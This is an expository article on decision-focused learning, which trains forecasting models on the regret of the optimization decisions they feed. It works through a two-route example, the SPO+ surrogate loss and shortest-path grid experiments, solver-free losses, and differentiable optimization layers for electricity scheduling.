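# Decision-focused learning: training forecasters on the quality of the decisions they lead to

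## How forecasts feed decisions, and two ways to train them

Decision-focused learning is a way of training forecasting models whose forecasts go into an optimizer, a program that searches for the best permitted action. Such problems are common. For example, a delivery firm forecasts travel times and then computes routes, and an investor forecasts returns and then buys a portfolio. People usually train the model for accuracy and only then give its forecasts to the optimizer. Decision-focused learning instead trains the model on the quality of the actions its forecasts lead to. It draws on machine learning and operations research (the study of how to run deliveries, inventory, timetables and the like), and is also called decision-aware learning or end-to-end learning.

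### From features to a cost

The features x are whatever the decision maker can observe before acting, such as the weather or last week's sales. A forecasting model h uses them to produce h(x), a forecast of the cost vector c, which lists the true cost for each road or product and is still unknown at this point. The downstream optimizer treats the forecast as if it were c and returns an action. Here w is any action the constraints permit, and w∗(·) is the rule that returns the lowest-cost permitted action for a given cost vector, so the chosen action is w∗(h(x)). The decision maker then incurs the true cost of that action, c′w∗(h(x)), where c′w is each true cost multiplied by the amount of that item the action uses, summed over all items.

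In the tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning*, Liu (2026) shows how forecasts feed decisions with three arrows, from features to forecast, from forecast to action, and from action to cost.

A forecast in this setting is one number per unknown cost, with no estimate of its spread. When the total cost is linear in c, the action with the lowest expected cost depends only on the average of c given the features, E[c | x], so the optimizer needs nothing else from the forecast. This does not hold for other cost structures. For example, a shop that loses more on an empty shelf than on a leftover item should not order the average demand.

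### The two training losses

Two-stage training, or predict-then-optimize, fits h by a measure of accuracy, usually the squared difference between h(x) and c averaged over past cases. The training program makes a forecast for a past case, compares it with what happened, adjusts the model's parameters slightly to shrink the difference, and moves on to the next case. The optimizer runs only after the fitting is over.

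Decision-focused learning puts the optimizer inside that loop. For each past case the program makes a forecast, solves the optimization problem with it, and works out what the resulting action would have cost under the true c. The parameters then move so as to lower the decision loss, or regret:

ℓ(h(x), c) = c′w∗(h(x)) − c′w∗(c)

The first term is the true cost of the action chosen from the forecast. The second is the true cost of the best action, which the optimizer would have returned if given c itself. Their difference is never negative, because no permitted action has a lower true cost than the best one. Since the second term does not depend on the forecast, minimizing regret is equivalent to minimizing the true cost of the chosen action. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) introduced this loss for problems with linear costs.

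Even in a tiny problem, a forecast with lower error can lead to higher regret. The survey *Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Kotary and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bag with room for one of two items, worth 2.5 and 3. Forecasts of 1.5 and 3 and of 2.5 and 2 have the same squared error, since each is wrong by 1 on one item, but the first leads to choosing the better item and the second to choosing the worse one. A forecast of 1.5 and 4 has twice the squared error of either, yet it still leads to the better item, because undervaluing the worse item and overvaluing the better one both favour the right choice.

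### Two routes, worked through

Suppose a driver can take either of two routes to the same place. The fixed route always costs 3. The cost of the variable route depends on the conditions x, which take the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 equally often (from dry roads to heavy snow, for example). It costs 2 at x = 0 and x = 1, 4 at x = 2, and 12 at x = 3. The cost vector c is therefore (3, 2) at x = 0 and x = 1, (3, 4) at x = 2, and (3, 12) at x = 3, and only its second entry needs a forecast. An action is either (1, 0), the fixed route, or (0, 1), the variable one. A driver who knew the costs in advance would take the variable route at x = 0 and x = 1 and the fixed route otherwise, for an average cost of 2.5.

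Now suppose the forecasting model must be a straight line. Least squares, the standard method for minimizing squared error, gives 0.2 + 3.2x. The table compares it with another line, 1.5 + x.

| Conditions x | True cost of variable route | Forecast 0.2 + 3.2x | Route chosen | Forecast 1.5 + x | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.2 | variable | 1.5 | variable |
| 1 | 2 | 3.4 | fixed | 2.5 | variable |
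| 2 | 4 | 6.6 | fixed | 3.5 | fixed |
| 3 | 12 | 9.8 | fixed | 4.5 | fixed |

The least-squares line misses by 1.8, 1.4, 2.6 and 2.2, for a mean squared error of 4.2, the lowest possible for a straight line. The other line misses by 0.5 under each of the first three conditions but by 7.5 under the last, for a mean squared error of 14.25.

The ranking reverses when the forecasts are judged by regret. At x = 1, the least-squares forecast gives a cost vector of (3, 3.4), so the optimizer chooses the fixed route. That route has a cost of 3, but the other route's actual cost is 2, so the decision loss is 3 − 2 = 1. The least-squares forecast leads to the right route under the other three conditions, where the loss is 0, so its average regret is 0.25. The line 1.5 + x leads to the right route every time, so its regret is 0.

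The accurate line leads to the wrong route at x = 1 because of the cost of 12 at x = 3. The true costs are flat at first and then climb steeply, so no straight line can follow them. Squared error weighs large misses heavily, so the best fit tilts upward to get near the 12, which raises the forecast at x = 1 above the fixed route's cost of 3. Without the fourth condition, least squares would give roughly 1.67 + x, which is almost the second line and leads to the right route under all four conditions. The exact cost at x = 3 doesn't affect the choice, because the fixed route is cheaper whether that cost is 4, 12 or 400. Liu's tutorial has a similar pair of routes, in which a least-squares line puts the switch between them near x = 4 when it belongs near x = 1.

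A perfect forecast would also have had zero regret, because the two terms of the decision loss are equal when h(x) equals c. Liu shows more generally that the decision loss is at most the size of the forecast error times the diameter of the set of permitted actions, so regret goes to zero as the error does. But zero regret does not require an accurate forecast. The forecast that missed by 7.5 had zero regret because it only had to fall on the correct side of 3.

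In the example, x determines the cost exactly, but in real data it usually does not. Suppose the 4 at x = 2 is an average of 2 and 6, each equally likely. Taking the fixed route is still the right choice, but on half of those days the other route would have cost 2, so the regret in hindsight is 1. Even the best possible forecast then has an average regret of 0.5 at x = 2. Liu shows that this minimum is the same for every forecast, so it cancels when one compares two of them.

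### What the two lines have in common, and where they differ

The straight line is a misspecified model, meaning that the family of models being fitted does not contain the true relation. This misspecification causes the problem here, and a richer family removes it. A quadratic curve fitted by least squares is 2.2 − 2.8x + 2x², with a mean squared error of 0.2 and zero regret. Decision-focused learning then cannot improve on two-stage training, which is why misspecification is central to the theory of when decision-focused learning helps.

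A second term, identifiability, concerns whether a single forecast minimizes the training loss. In the example, only one line achieves the minimum squared error of 4.2. Many lines tie on the decision loss, because every rising line that crosses 3 between x = 1 and x = 2 has a regret of 0. One of these is −0.3 + 3.2x, the least-squares line moved down by half a unit, which has a squared error of 4.45. Another is −1,497 + 1,000x, which predicts that the variable route costs 1,503 at x = 3. The decision loss doesn't distinguish between these two lines, so training on it can produce either an accurate forecast or a very inaccurate one.

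Elmachtoub and Grigas found the same thing in a two-road example with 20 data points, where both roads' costs were unknown and a separate line predicted each. Any pair of lines that crossed in the right narrow interval had zero training loss, and the pair they plotted looked nothing like the data. They suggested adding some squared error to the training loss to avoid such fits.

The ties also make training awkward. If the intercept of the least-squares line is lowered from 0.2 to 0.1, the regret stays at 0.25. It doesn't change until the intercept passes −0.2, when it drops at once to 0. Most small adjustments to the parameters therefore have no effect on the loss, so a training program that works by small adjustments has no direction to follow. Practitioners instead train on a surrogate loss, a smoother stand-in, but a surrogate does not always break the tie. Xu, Mou and colleagues (2026),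 in *Geometric Identification in Predict-Then-Optimize Learning*, give a case in which the true cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 and 2. Under a widely used surrogate, every forecast from 1 upwards is equally good, although the average cost is 1.5.

The decision loss determines the policy, up to ties in cost. A policy is the rule that maps what the driver observes to what the driver does, and each line, combined with the optimizer, gives one. The first line's policy is "take the variable route only at x = 0", and the second's is "take it at x = 0 or 1". Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, define such an induced policy for any forecasting model, so two-stage training also produces a policy, but it scores the forecasts rather than the decisions they lead to. Two lines that induce the same policy always get the same decision loss, however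 far apart their forecasts are.

Calibration is another property, easily confused with accuracy. It means that forecasts agree with outcomes on average. In the example that opens *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026), it should rain on 20% of the days for which the forecast was a 20% chance of rain. For the driver, the average cost over all days with a given cost forecast should equal that forecast. Neither line is calibrated. For example, on every day that the least-squares forecast is 3.4, the cost is 2. A forecast of 5 on every day is calibrated, because 5 is the average of the four costs, but its mean squared error is 17 and its regret is 0.5, both worse than for either line. A forecast of 2 at x = 0 and 1 and of 8 at x = 2 and 3 is also calibrated, with an error of 8 and no regret. Calibration does make forecasts safe to act on in a limited sense. According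 to the lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), someone who sees a calibrated forecast but not the features behind it can do no better than act as if the forecast were true, so a driver who hears only "5" every day should take the fixed route.

Predictive honesty, the last term, is the hardest to make precise. A forecast is honest if it is the model's best estimate of the quantity on its label. The least-squares forecast of 9.8 at x = 3 is wrong, but it is an honest estimate of 12 within the limits of a straight line. The other line's forecast of 4.5 is hardly an estimate of 12, because any other number above 3 would have served the same purpose.

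Even an honest forecast needs a label that specifies which estimate it is. Suppose someone has to give a single number for the variable route without knowing x. The best answer is the mean, 5, under squared error, but a median, which here is any number from 2 to 4, under absolute error. For this reason, Gneiting (2009) argued in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that forecasters should either learn in advance how they will be scored or receive an explicit request, such as "forecast the mean".

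Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three things people want from a weather forecast. It should match the forecaster's own judgment, match what happens, and benefit those who use it to make decisions. Two-stage training aims at the second and decision-focused learning at the third, while predictive honesty is closest to the first. In AI safety, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, define honesty more strictly. They count a predictor as honest if it is calibrated, fair and non-strategic, where non-strategic means that no preference about the effects of an answer influences the answer. Their definition allows honest mistakes, but it is much less clear that it allows a line chosen because of the routes it leads to.

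This matters mainly because people also read and reuse the forecasts that the optimizer uses. Hu and colleagues see a practical advantage in two-stage training because its output can be read as a prediction, so a planner can examine it and ask what would happen if the constraints changed.

If a toll raises the cost of the fixed route from 3 to 5, the variable route becomes the better choice at x = 2 as well. With the least-squares forecasts, the driver chooses wrongly only at x = 2, and the average regret is again 0.25. With 1.5 + x, the forecast never reaches 5, so the driver takes the variable route even at x = 3 and pays 12 instead of 5. The average regret rises from 0 to 1.75. The tied line −0.3 + 3.2x would have given an average regret of 0.25, but the decision loss did not favour it over 1.5 + x.

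We cannot tell from four made-up numbers how often this happens in practice, and Xu and colleagues, who raise the same worry about reused forecasts, treat it as a hypothesis to test on data. Training a forecasting model on decisions therefore raises two questions: how much cost it saves compared with an accurate forecast, and what a reader can no longer learn from the resulting forecasts.

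## The smart predict-then-optimize loss on shortest paths

Elmachtoub and Grigas tested their loss on a larger routing problem than the two-route example, a five-by-five grid of junctions. A vehicle starts at the northwest corner and has to reach the southeast corner, moving only south or east. The grid has 40 road segments, or edges, so the model has to forecast 40 costs. The optimizer then finds the path with the lowest total forecast cost among the 70 possible paths, each of which uses eight edges. An action w is a list of 40 entries, with a 1 for every edge on the path and a 0 for every other edge, so c′w is the total cost of the path.

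### Corners and cones

Finding the lowest-cost path is a linear program, a problem in which both the cost and the constraints are linear in the action. Linear constraints enclose a solid with flat faces, and a linear cost reaches its lowest value at one of the solid's corners. On the grid, the corners are the 70 paths, so when the forecast changes, the optimizer's answer either stays at the same corner or jumps to another.

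Liu describes the same geometry in terms of costs. Each corner has a set of cost vectors for which it is the cheapest. These sets divide up the space of cost vectors and meet only at their boundaries, where two or more paths tie. With two routes, the space is a plane, and the sets are the halves on either side of the line where both routes cost the same. A forecast leads to the best path whenever it lies in the same set as the true costs, however far it is from them.

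Each set is a cone, meaning that it contains every positive multiple of each of its members. A forecast in seconds therefore leads to the same path as one in minutes, and a forecast that is ten times too high on every edge leads to the same path as a correct one. Adding the same amount to every edge doesn't change the path on this grid either, because every path has eight edges. But a forecast of zero everywhere makes all the paths tie. If the loss counted the best of the tied paths, a model could reach zero regret by always forecasting zero, so Elmachtoub and Grigas count the worst of them.

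As with the two routes, regret gives a training program no direction to follow, because it is constant inside each cone. Its gradient, the rate at which it changes as each forecast changes, is therefore zero there. At a boundary the regret jumps, so it has no gradient. Liu shows that the expected regret, which averages over many possible true costs, also has a zero gradient at almost every forecast, because a small move inside a cone does not change the action, whatever the true costs are.

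One solution is to use a model that doesn't need gradients. Elmachtoub, Liang and McNellis (2020), in *Decision Trees for Decision-Making under the Predict-then-Optimize Framework*, trained decision trees directly on regret and included forecasts of travel times for shortest paths in their tests. A decision tree sorts cases with a series of questions about the features and makes one forecast for each resulting group. A program can build the tree by comparing possible questions, so this method works even when the loss is flat. Linear models and neural networks usually need a surrogate loss.

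### Deriving SPO+

Elmachtoub and Grigas called their surrogate SPO+, after "smart predict-then-optimize". Here ĉ denotes the forecast h(x). The derivation has three steps, each of which replaces the regret with something at least as large.

1. Subtract a multiple α of the forecast cost from the true cost, and add it back. All the actions that are optimal for ĉ have the same forecast cost, ĉ′w∗(ĉ), so the regret equals the maximum of (c − αĉ)′w over those actions, plus αĉ′w∗(ĉ) − c′w∗(c). Then take the maximum over all permitted actions instead, which can only raise it. The multiple α works as a penalty on actions that look expensive under the forecast. In a linear program, a large enough α makes the new expression equal to the regret.
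2. Set α to 2. The right α differs from case to case, so this is an approximation. Elmachtoub and Grigas justify it by noting that a common multiplier only rescales the forecasts, and rescaling changes no decision.
3. Replace ĉ′w∗(ĉ), the lowest forecast cost, with ĉ′w∗(c), the forecast cost of the truly best action. The second can't be lower than the first.

The result is

SPO+(ĉ, c) = max over w of (c − 2ĉ)′w + 2ĉ′w∗(c) − c′w∗(c)

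This loss is never below the regret. It is also convex in ĉ, so it has no valleys in which training could get stuck short of the lowest point. The third step makes it convex. Its slope is

2(w∗(c) − w∗(2ĉ − c))

Strictly speaking, this is a subgradient, because the loss has kinks where several slopes are valid. The vector 2ĉ − c is the true cost plus twice the forecast error, so for each training case the program solves the path problem with the errors doubled and compares the result with the best path under the true costs. If an edge is only on the best path, its slope is 2, and a training step lowers its forecast cost. If an edge is only on the path found with doubled errors, its slope is −2, and its forecast cost rises. The forecasts for the remaining edges don't change.

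For example, take the two-route driver at x = 1, and list the variable route first. The true costs are (2, 3), and the least-squares forecast of (3.4, 3) has a regret of 1. To find SPO+, compute c − 2ĉ = (−4.8, −3), whose maximum over the two routes is −3. The second term is 2 × 3.4 = 6.8, and the third is 2, so SPO+ is −3 + 6.8 − 2 = 1.8. Since 2ĉ − c = (4.8, 3) also favours the second route, the slope is 2((1, 0) − (0, 1)) = (2, −2). A training step lowers the forecast for the first route and raises it for the second. (In this example the driver already knows the second cost, so only the first forecast would move.)

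The regret falls to zero once the first forecast drops below 3, but training on SPO+ keeps lowering the forecast until it reaches 2.5, the midpoint between the true cost of 2 and the rival's cost of 3. Below 2.5, the forecast would still lead to the right route if its error were doubled. Elmachtoub and Grigas show that when the decision is only between two labels, SPO+ is the same as the hinge loss, which classifiers called support vector machines use to keep cases well away from the boundary.

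This margin changes the ranking of the lines in the two-route example. The line 1.5 + x had no regret, but its forecast of 4.5 at x = 3 is well short of 7.5, the midpoint between 3 and 12. Its average SPO+ loss is 1.5, compared with 0.45 for the least-squares line. The line −0.7 + 3.2x, which is the least-squares line moved down by 0.9, has no SPO+ loss. Any line with no SPO+ loss must forecast at least 7.5 at x = 3, so it would have kept the driver off the 12-cost route after the toll went up to 5. SPO+ sets a minimum distance from the boundary but no maximum, so even the absurd line −1,497 + 1,000x has no SPO+ loss.

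### When SPO+ recovers the average cost

Elmachtoub and Grigas also proved a consistency theorem, which says when minimizing SPO+ gives the average cost. It assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any function of the features. Its conditions concern the distribution of the cost vector given the features:

- The distribution has positive density everywhere, so no cost vector is impossible.
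- It is symmetric about its mean.
- The mean cost vector has a single best action.
- There is more than one permitted action.

Under these conditions, the conditional mean E[c | x] is the only forecast that minimizes the expected SPO+ loss, and it also minimizes the expected regret. The normal distribution satisfies the first two conditions.

The main step of the proof uses the fact that the average slope is zero at the minimum, so w∗(c) and w∗(2ĉ − c) must have the same average. If ĉ is the mean and the distribution is symmetric, 2ĉ − c is the mirror image of c and has the same distribution, so the averages match. The positive density rules out any other minimum.

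The theorem matters because many forecasts can have the same regret, so regret alone can't determine which of them estimates the average edge costs. When its conditions hold, training on SPO+ favours the mean among these forecasts, and a reader can take the predicted value on an edge as an estimate of its average cost.

However, real travel times violate the first two conditions. They are never negative, and occasional long delays make them lopsided. Suppose a bypass always takes 20 minutes, while a tunnel takes 19 minutes on four days out of five and 29 on the fifth, and the driver can't tell beforehand which kind of day it will be. The tunnel averages 21 minutes, which is also what least squares would forecast, so the bypass is the better choice. But the forecast that minimizes the average SPO+ loss is 19.5, which would lead the driver to take the tunnel. On 19-minute days, the loss rises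 as the forecast goes above 19.5, the midpoint between the two routes' times. On 29-minute days, it rises as the forecast drops below the midpoint of 24.5. The two slopes are equally steep, however long the delay, so the average loss is lowest at the midpoint for the more frequent 19-minute days.

Symmetry alone is not enough either. The costs in the tied case from Xu and colleagues are symmetric about their mean, but they always lie between 1 and 2. Elmachtoub and Grigas give another symmetric example, in which a minimizer of SPO+ leads to the wrong action.

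They also point out that least squares is consistent and recovers the mean without assuming symmetry, so the theorem is no reason to prefer SPO+. The case for SPO+ is that it does better when the model is misspecified, where the theorem does not apply. The forecasts of a linear model trained on SPO+ are therefore not guaranteed to estimate the average.

### The grid experiments

To test SPO+ under misspecification, Elmachtoub and Grigas simulated data in which they could control how far the true relationship between features and costs was from linear. Each case had five features drawn from a normal distribution, and a random table determined which features affected which edge. To calculate each edge's cost, they added up the relevant features, divided by √5, added 3, raised the result to a power (the degree, set to 1, 2, 4, 6 or 8), and added 1. In half of the settings, they also multiplied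 each cost by a random number between 0.5 and 1.5.

A linear model is correct at degree 1 and increasingly wrong at higher degrees. For an edge whose cost depends on three of the features, moving their sum from one standard deviation below average to one above raises the cost by about half at degree 1, but multiplies it by about eight at degree 4 and by nearly seventy at degree 8. Few real roads have costs that vary that much, so it is best to treat the highest degrees as stress tests.

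The experiments compared random forests, which average many decision trees and can fit nonlinear relationships, with linear models trained on SPO+, squared error or absolute error. The training sets had 100, 1,000 or 5,000 cases, with 50 simulations for each setting. The score was the total regret on 10,000 new cases, divided by the total cost of the best paths.

At degrees 1 and 2, the three linear models did about equally well, with least squares slightly ahead when the costs were noisy. As the degree rose, SPO+ generally became the best. The random forests matched it only with 5,000 training cases and were usually the worst with fewer. A richer model removes misspecification, as the quadratic curve did for the driver, but it may need more data than is available.

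Elmachtoub and Grigas published these results as box plots. Wan and Liu (2026), in *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize*, ran nearly the same experiment with noisy costs and reported the numbers. The average regret over 20 trials with 1,600 training cases, as a percentage of the best possible cost, was as follows:

| Degree | Least squares | SPO+ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5 | 15.6 |
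| 2 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| 4 | 8.8 | 7.6 |
| 6 | 12.8 | 8.0 |
| 8 | 21.6 | 10.3 |

The regret of about 15.5% at degree 1 comes almost entirely from unpredictable noise. The regret due to noise changes with the degree, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. SPO+ halves the regret at degree 8, but at degree 4, where costs already vary eightfold, it reduces regret by just over one percentage point. With only 200 training cases at degree 1, SPO+ had slightly higher regret than least squares, at 16.8% against 16.1%.

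### Perturbing the forecasts

Training with SPO+ step by step is slow because every step solves an optimization problem for each case it uses. In Wan and Liu's runs, 100 passes through 1,600 cases meant solving 160,000 path problems. At degree 8 this took 1,048 seconds, compared with 11 for least squares. Training takes even longer when the optimization problem is harder than finding a shortest path. For the grid problem, Elmachtoub and Grigas avoided the repeated solving by writing the whole training problem as one large linear program, but they note that this approach scales less well to large datasets.

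Other methods for dealing with the flat loss also call the solver. Some researchers smooth the optimizer itself and differentiate through it, as in the power-plant case below. Others add random noise to the forecast many times, solve the problem each time, and average the resulting actions. This average changes gradually with the forecast, which gives training a slope to follow. With normal noise of standard deviation 1 on both costs, the forecast (3.4, 3) leads to the first route 39% of the time. Lowering the 3.4 to 3.3 raises this to 42%.

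The perturbed Fenchel–Young loss (PFYL) uses this idea. Its gradient is the best action minus the average action under noise, so it resembles the SPO+ slope, with random errors in place of doubled ones. On the grid, PFYL did as well as SPO+ at degree 8, with a regret of 10.4%, but took 1,379 seconds. Another method, DBB, shifts the forecast by a multiple of the true costs and compares the optimizer's answers before and after. Its regret was 29.2%, worse than least squares, but Wan and Liu used only one shift size, and another might have done better.

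Another option is to use the gradient of squared error as well. Elmachtoub and Grigas had suggested mixing squared error with the decision loss, but simply adding the two can work poorly. In *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning*, Jeon, Bae and colleagues (2025) compared the two gradients while training on a budget allocation problem. The prediction-loss gradient was typically 10 to 1,000 times larger, and the two often pointed in conflicting directions, so training on their sum was close to ordinary training for accuracy. Their method first scales both gradients to the same length. It starts training in the direction halfway between them and, in one version, gradually turns toward the decision gradient.

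### Training without the solver

Since 2025, researchers have proposed losses that need no solver during training. Berden, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues (2025), in *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning for Linear Optimization Problems*, start from a basic fact about linear programs: a corner is optimal if and only if none of its neighbouring corners is cheaper. On the grid, the neighbours of a path are the paths that leave it once and rejoin it later. Before training, their program lists the neighbours of the best action in each case. The loss, called LAVA, then adds up a penalty for each neighbour:

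max(forecast cost of the best action − forecast cost of the neighbour, −ε)

For the driver's forecast of (3.4, 3), the only neighbour is the fixed route, and the loss is 3.4 − 3 = 0.4. The forecast for the best action must be lower than its neighbour's by at least a small margin ε, set to 0.1, but widening the gap beyond ε doesn't reduce the loss further. When Berden and colleagues removed this limit, the regret on shortest paths rose from 6% to 24%.

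LAVA uses the true costs only to find the best action, so a company with a record of optimal past decisions can train on those without knowing the costs. But the loss doesn't tie the forecasts to minutes or dollars, because they only have to put the right action ahead of its neighbours by a fixed margin.

Wan and Liu take a different approach with a loss called WISE. They use two facts about regret. Rescaling a forecast doesn't change it, while doubling the true costs doubles it. WISE therefore shrinks every true cost vector to length 1, measures the squared error against that, and multiplies the result by the original length:

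WISE(ĉ, c) = ‖c‖ · ‖ĉ − c/‖c‖‖²

where ‖c‖ is the length of c. The table compares these methods on the grid at degree 8. Regret is in per cent and training time in seconds.

| Method | Regret, Berden and colleagues | Time | Regret, Wan and Liu | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 14.4 | under 0.1 | 21.6 | 11 |
| SPO+ | 5.2 | 19 | 10.3 | 1,048 |
| PFYL | 5.5 | 30 | 10.4 | 1,379 |
| LAVA | 6.0 | 13 | 11.5 | 49 |
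| WISE | – | – | 14.6 | 13 |

The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because Berden and colleagues used costs without noise, divided the regret by the cost actually incurred, and stopped training once the results no longer improved. But the methods that appear in both sets rank in the same order.

The grid is an unfavourable case for LAVA because listing a path's neighbours takes a lot of computation. On randomly generated linear programs, its regret was 1.6%, compared with 1.5% for SPO+ and 13.6% for least squares, and training took 6 seconds instead of 180. LAVA seems to need more data. With 200 training cases at degree 8, Wan and Liu measured a regret of 25.9% for LAVA, 23.9% for least squares and 12.7% for SPO+.

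The WISE formula doesn't use the grid, so it would produce the same model for any road network with the same costs. Yet it closes more than half of the gap between least squares and SPO+ at degree 8, probably because it gives less weight to cases with extreme costs. Those cases dominate squared error, just as the single cost of 12 tilted the driver's least-squares line. If so, much of SPO+'s advantage over least squares in this experiment comes from squared error's sensitivity to extreme values, and a smaller part comes from using information about which paths compete. The original experiments are consistent with this, since absolute error, which is also less sensitive to extremes, did better than squared error at high degrees.

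WISE also has a clearer relation to the average cost than SPO+ does. Wan and Liu prove, without any symmetry condition, that the best forecast for a model that can represent any function is E[c | x] divided by the average length of c given x. This forecast has the right proportions, so if one edge costs twice as much as another on average, its forecast is twice as high. It lacks only the units, which a second model that forecasts the average length could restore. But if the model is misspecified, the proportions can be wrong too.

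## Scheduling power plants by training through the optimizer

On the grid of junctions, costs are linear, so the optimizer's answer either stays the same or jumps to another path. If the cost is curved, so that each extra unit of error adds more cost than the one before, the best action usually moves a little whenever the forecast does. Training can then follow the slope of the true cost, without a surrogate. Donti, Amos and Kolter (2017), in *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization*, trained a neural network this way to forecast electricity demand for a grid operator.

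### The scheduling problem

Each day the operator decides how much electricity to generate in each of the next 24 hours, before knowing the demand. If zᵢ is the scheduled generation in hour i and yᵢ is the demand, the problem is to minimize

Σ E[50·max(yᵢ − zᵢ, 0) + 0.5·max(zᵢ − yᵢ, 0) + ½(zᵢ − yᵢ)²]

over the 24 hours, subject to |zᵢ − zᵢ₋₁| ≤ 0.4.

The penalty is 50 for a unit of shortage and only 0.5 for a unit of excess, and the squared term adds a penalty for large mismatches. The constraint is a ramp limit, because power plants can't change their output quickly. Donti and colleagues chose these numbers as a reasonable stand-in for an operator's real costs.

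The cost isn't linear in demand, so the best schedule depends on how widely demand varies as well as on its mean. The network forecasts the mean for each hour, and the optimizer models demand as normally distributed around it, with a fixed variance estimated from the forecast errors. Because shortages are so expensive, the best schedule lies above the mean, by 0.22 if the standard deviation is 0.1 and there is no ramp limit.

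### A gradient through a solved problem

Training the network on the cost of its schedules requires calculating how a small change in a parameter would affect that cost. By the chain rule, this is a product of three slopes: cost with respect to schedule, schedule with respect to forecast, and forecast with respect to parameter. The second is difficult to calculate because a solver produces the schedule, and there is usually no formula for the schedule in terms of the forecast.

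Amos and Kolter (2017), in *OptNet*, showed how to calculate this slope for quadratic programs, which have a quadratic cost and linear constraints. Their method makes the optimizer one layer of a neural network, known as a differentiable optimization layer. It has four steps:

1. Write down the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a set of equations and inequalities that hold at the best solution. They include a multiplier λ for each constraint, which measures how strongly the constraint holds the solution back.
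2. Differentiate the equations. They must still hold after a small change in the forecast, so this gives the relation between that change and the changes in the solution and the multipliers.
3. Solve the resulting linear equations for the change in the solution.
4. Multiply by the other two slopes.

For example, suppose one plant with a capacity of 10 has to match the demand in a single hour. The optimizer minimizes ½(z − ŷ)² subject to z ≤ 10, where ŷ is the forecast. The KKT equations are

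z − ŷ + λ = 0

λ(z − 10) = 0

with z ≤ 10 and λ ≥ 0. According to the second equation, either the plant runs at capacity or the multiplier is zero. Differentiating both gives

dz − dŷ + dλ = 0

λ dz + (z − 10) dλ = 0

Now suppose the forecast is θx, where θ is the parameter and the feature x is 2. The true demand is 9, so the true cost is ½(z − 9)².

If θ is 4, the forecast is 8 and the constraint does not bind, so the solution is z = 8 and λ = 0. The last equation becomes −2dλ = 0, so dλ is zero and dz = dŷ. The schedule therefore moves one for one with the forecast. The cost has a slope of 8 − 9 = −1 with respect to the schedule, and the forecast has a slope of 2 with respect to θ, so the gradient is −1 × 1 × 2 = −2. A gradient descent step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises θ to 4.2 and the forecast to 8.4, which lowers the cost from 0.5 to 0.18.

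If θ is 6, the forecast is 12 and the constraint binds. The solution is z = 10 and λ = 2, so the last equation becomes 2dz = 0. The schedule doesn't move with the forecast, and the gradient is 1 × 0 × 2 = 0. The plant generates one unit too much, but training leaves the forecast at 12. (At a forecast of exactly 10, the equations have no unique solution, because the slope is 1 on one side and 0 on the other.)

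In the 24-hour problem, a binding ramp limit links the schedules of neighbouring hours. In a two-hour example with only the squared term in the cost, raising the forecast for either hour by 1 raises the schedule in both by ½ when the limit binds. A forecast error at six o'clock then also affects the schedule at five. Squared error doesn't measure this effect because it scores each hour separately.

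Computing the gradient adds little time, because Amos and Kolter's solver has already done most of the necessary matrix work in finding the solution. The expected cost in the scheduling problem isn't exactly quadratic, so Donti and colleagues solved a series of quadratic approximations and differentiated through the last one.

### What training did to costs and forecasts

Donti and colleagues trained a network on seven years of data from a real grid and tested it on the following 1.75 years. The network's inputs included the previous day's demand and temperature, the next day's temperature forecast, and indicators for weekends and holidays. They compared training it on squared error, on squared error with extra weight for cases that had led to high costs, and on the scheduling cost itself.

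Over ten runs, training on the scheduling cost lowered that cost by 38.6% compared with training for accuracy and by 8.6% compared with the weighted version. If the accuracy-trained network's cost is set to 100, the weighted version's is about 67 and the cost-trained network's is about 61. Reweighting therefore achieved most of the gain, though its results varied widely between runs. It also requires a separate cost for each forecast, which many problems don't have. Donti and colleagues also tried a network that produced schedules directly, without forecasting demand, but it did not learn to stay within the ramp limits.

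The accuracy-trained network still had the lowest forecast error, so training on cost made the demand forecasts less accurate. The paper doesn't report whether they became too high or too low. One likely reason is the fixed variance, which Donti and colleagues knew to be unrealistic. Suppose the mean demand in some hour is 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but the optimizer assumes 0.1. Without a ramp limit, an accurate forecast of 1 leads to a schedule of 1.22, when the best schedule is 1.42. A forecast of 1.2 leads to the best schedule. The network can therefore correct for the wrong variance by overstating the mean, but a planner who read 1.2 as expected demand would overestimate demand. This also suggests that some of the 38.6% improvement could have come from forecasting the variance better.

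The gain was less certain in a second task, where the network forecast electricity prices for a battery that charges and discharges over a day. Training on cost gave a better average result under all four settings of the battery's costs, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Training on cost did make the results less variable.

### Smoothing discrete choices

Many decisions are discrete, such as whether an advertiser buys a channel. Wilder, Dilkina and Tambe (2018), in *Melding the Data-Decisions Pipeline*, extended the method to such problems by training on a smoothed version that allows fractional choices, such as half a channel. If the cost is linear, they also add a small penalty, γ times the sum of the squared choices, which makes the problem quadratic. Without the penalty, the cost would have no curvature and the dz term would disappear from the first differentiated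 equation. They remove the penalty after training, so the final decisions are discrete again.

For problems with diminishing returns, such as when each extra channel reaches fewer new customers, they instead treat each choice as a probability and optimize the expected result.

Wilder and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In the first, a model predicts how likely each of 100 advertising channels is to reach each of 500 customers, and the optimizer picks the channels. In the second, the model uses the words in scientific papers to predict which papers cite each other, and the optimizer pairs them up. In the third, the model uses viewers' ratings to predict which actors appear in which films, and the optimizer picks films that cover as many actors as possible. The table gives the average results; higher is better.

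| Model | Customers reached, 10 channels | Correct pairs | Actors covered, 10 films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-trained network, 1 layer | 72.6 | 2.50 | 29.8 |
| Decision-trained network, 2 layers | 67.6 | 6.15 | 26.3 |
| Accuracy-trained network, 1 layer | 45.6 | 2.99 | 8.4 |
| Accuracy-trained network, 2 layers | 18.9 | 3.49 | 22.8 |
| Accuracy-trained random forest | 72.4 | 3.66 | 15.7 |
| Random decisions | 18.9 | 2.45 | 16.2 |

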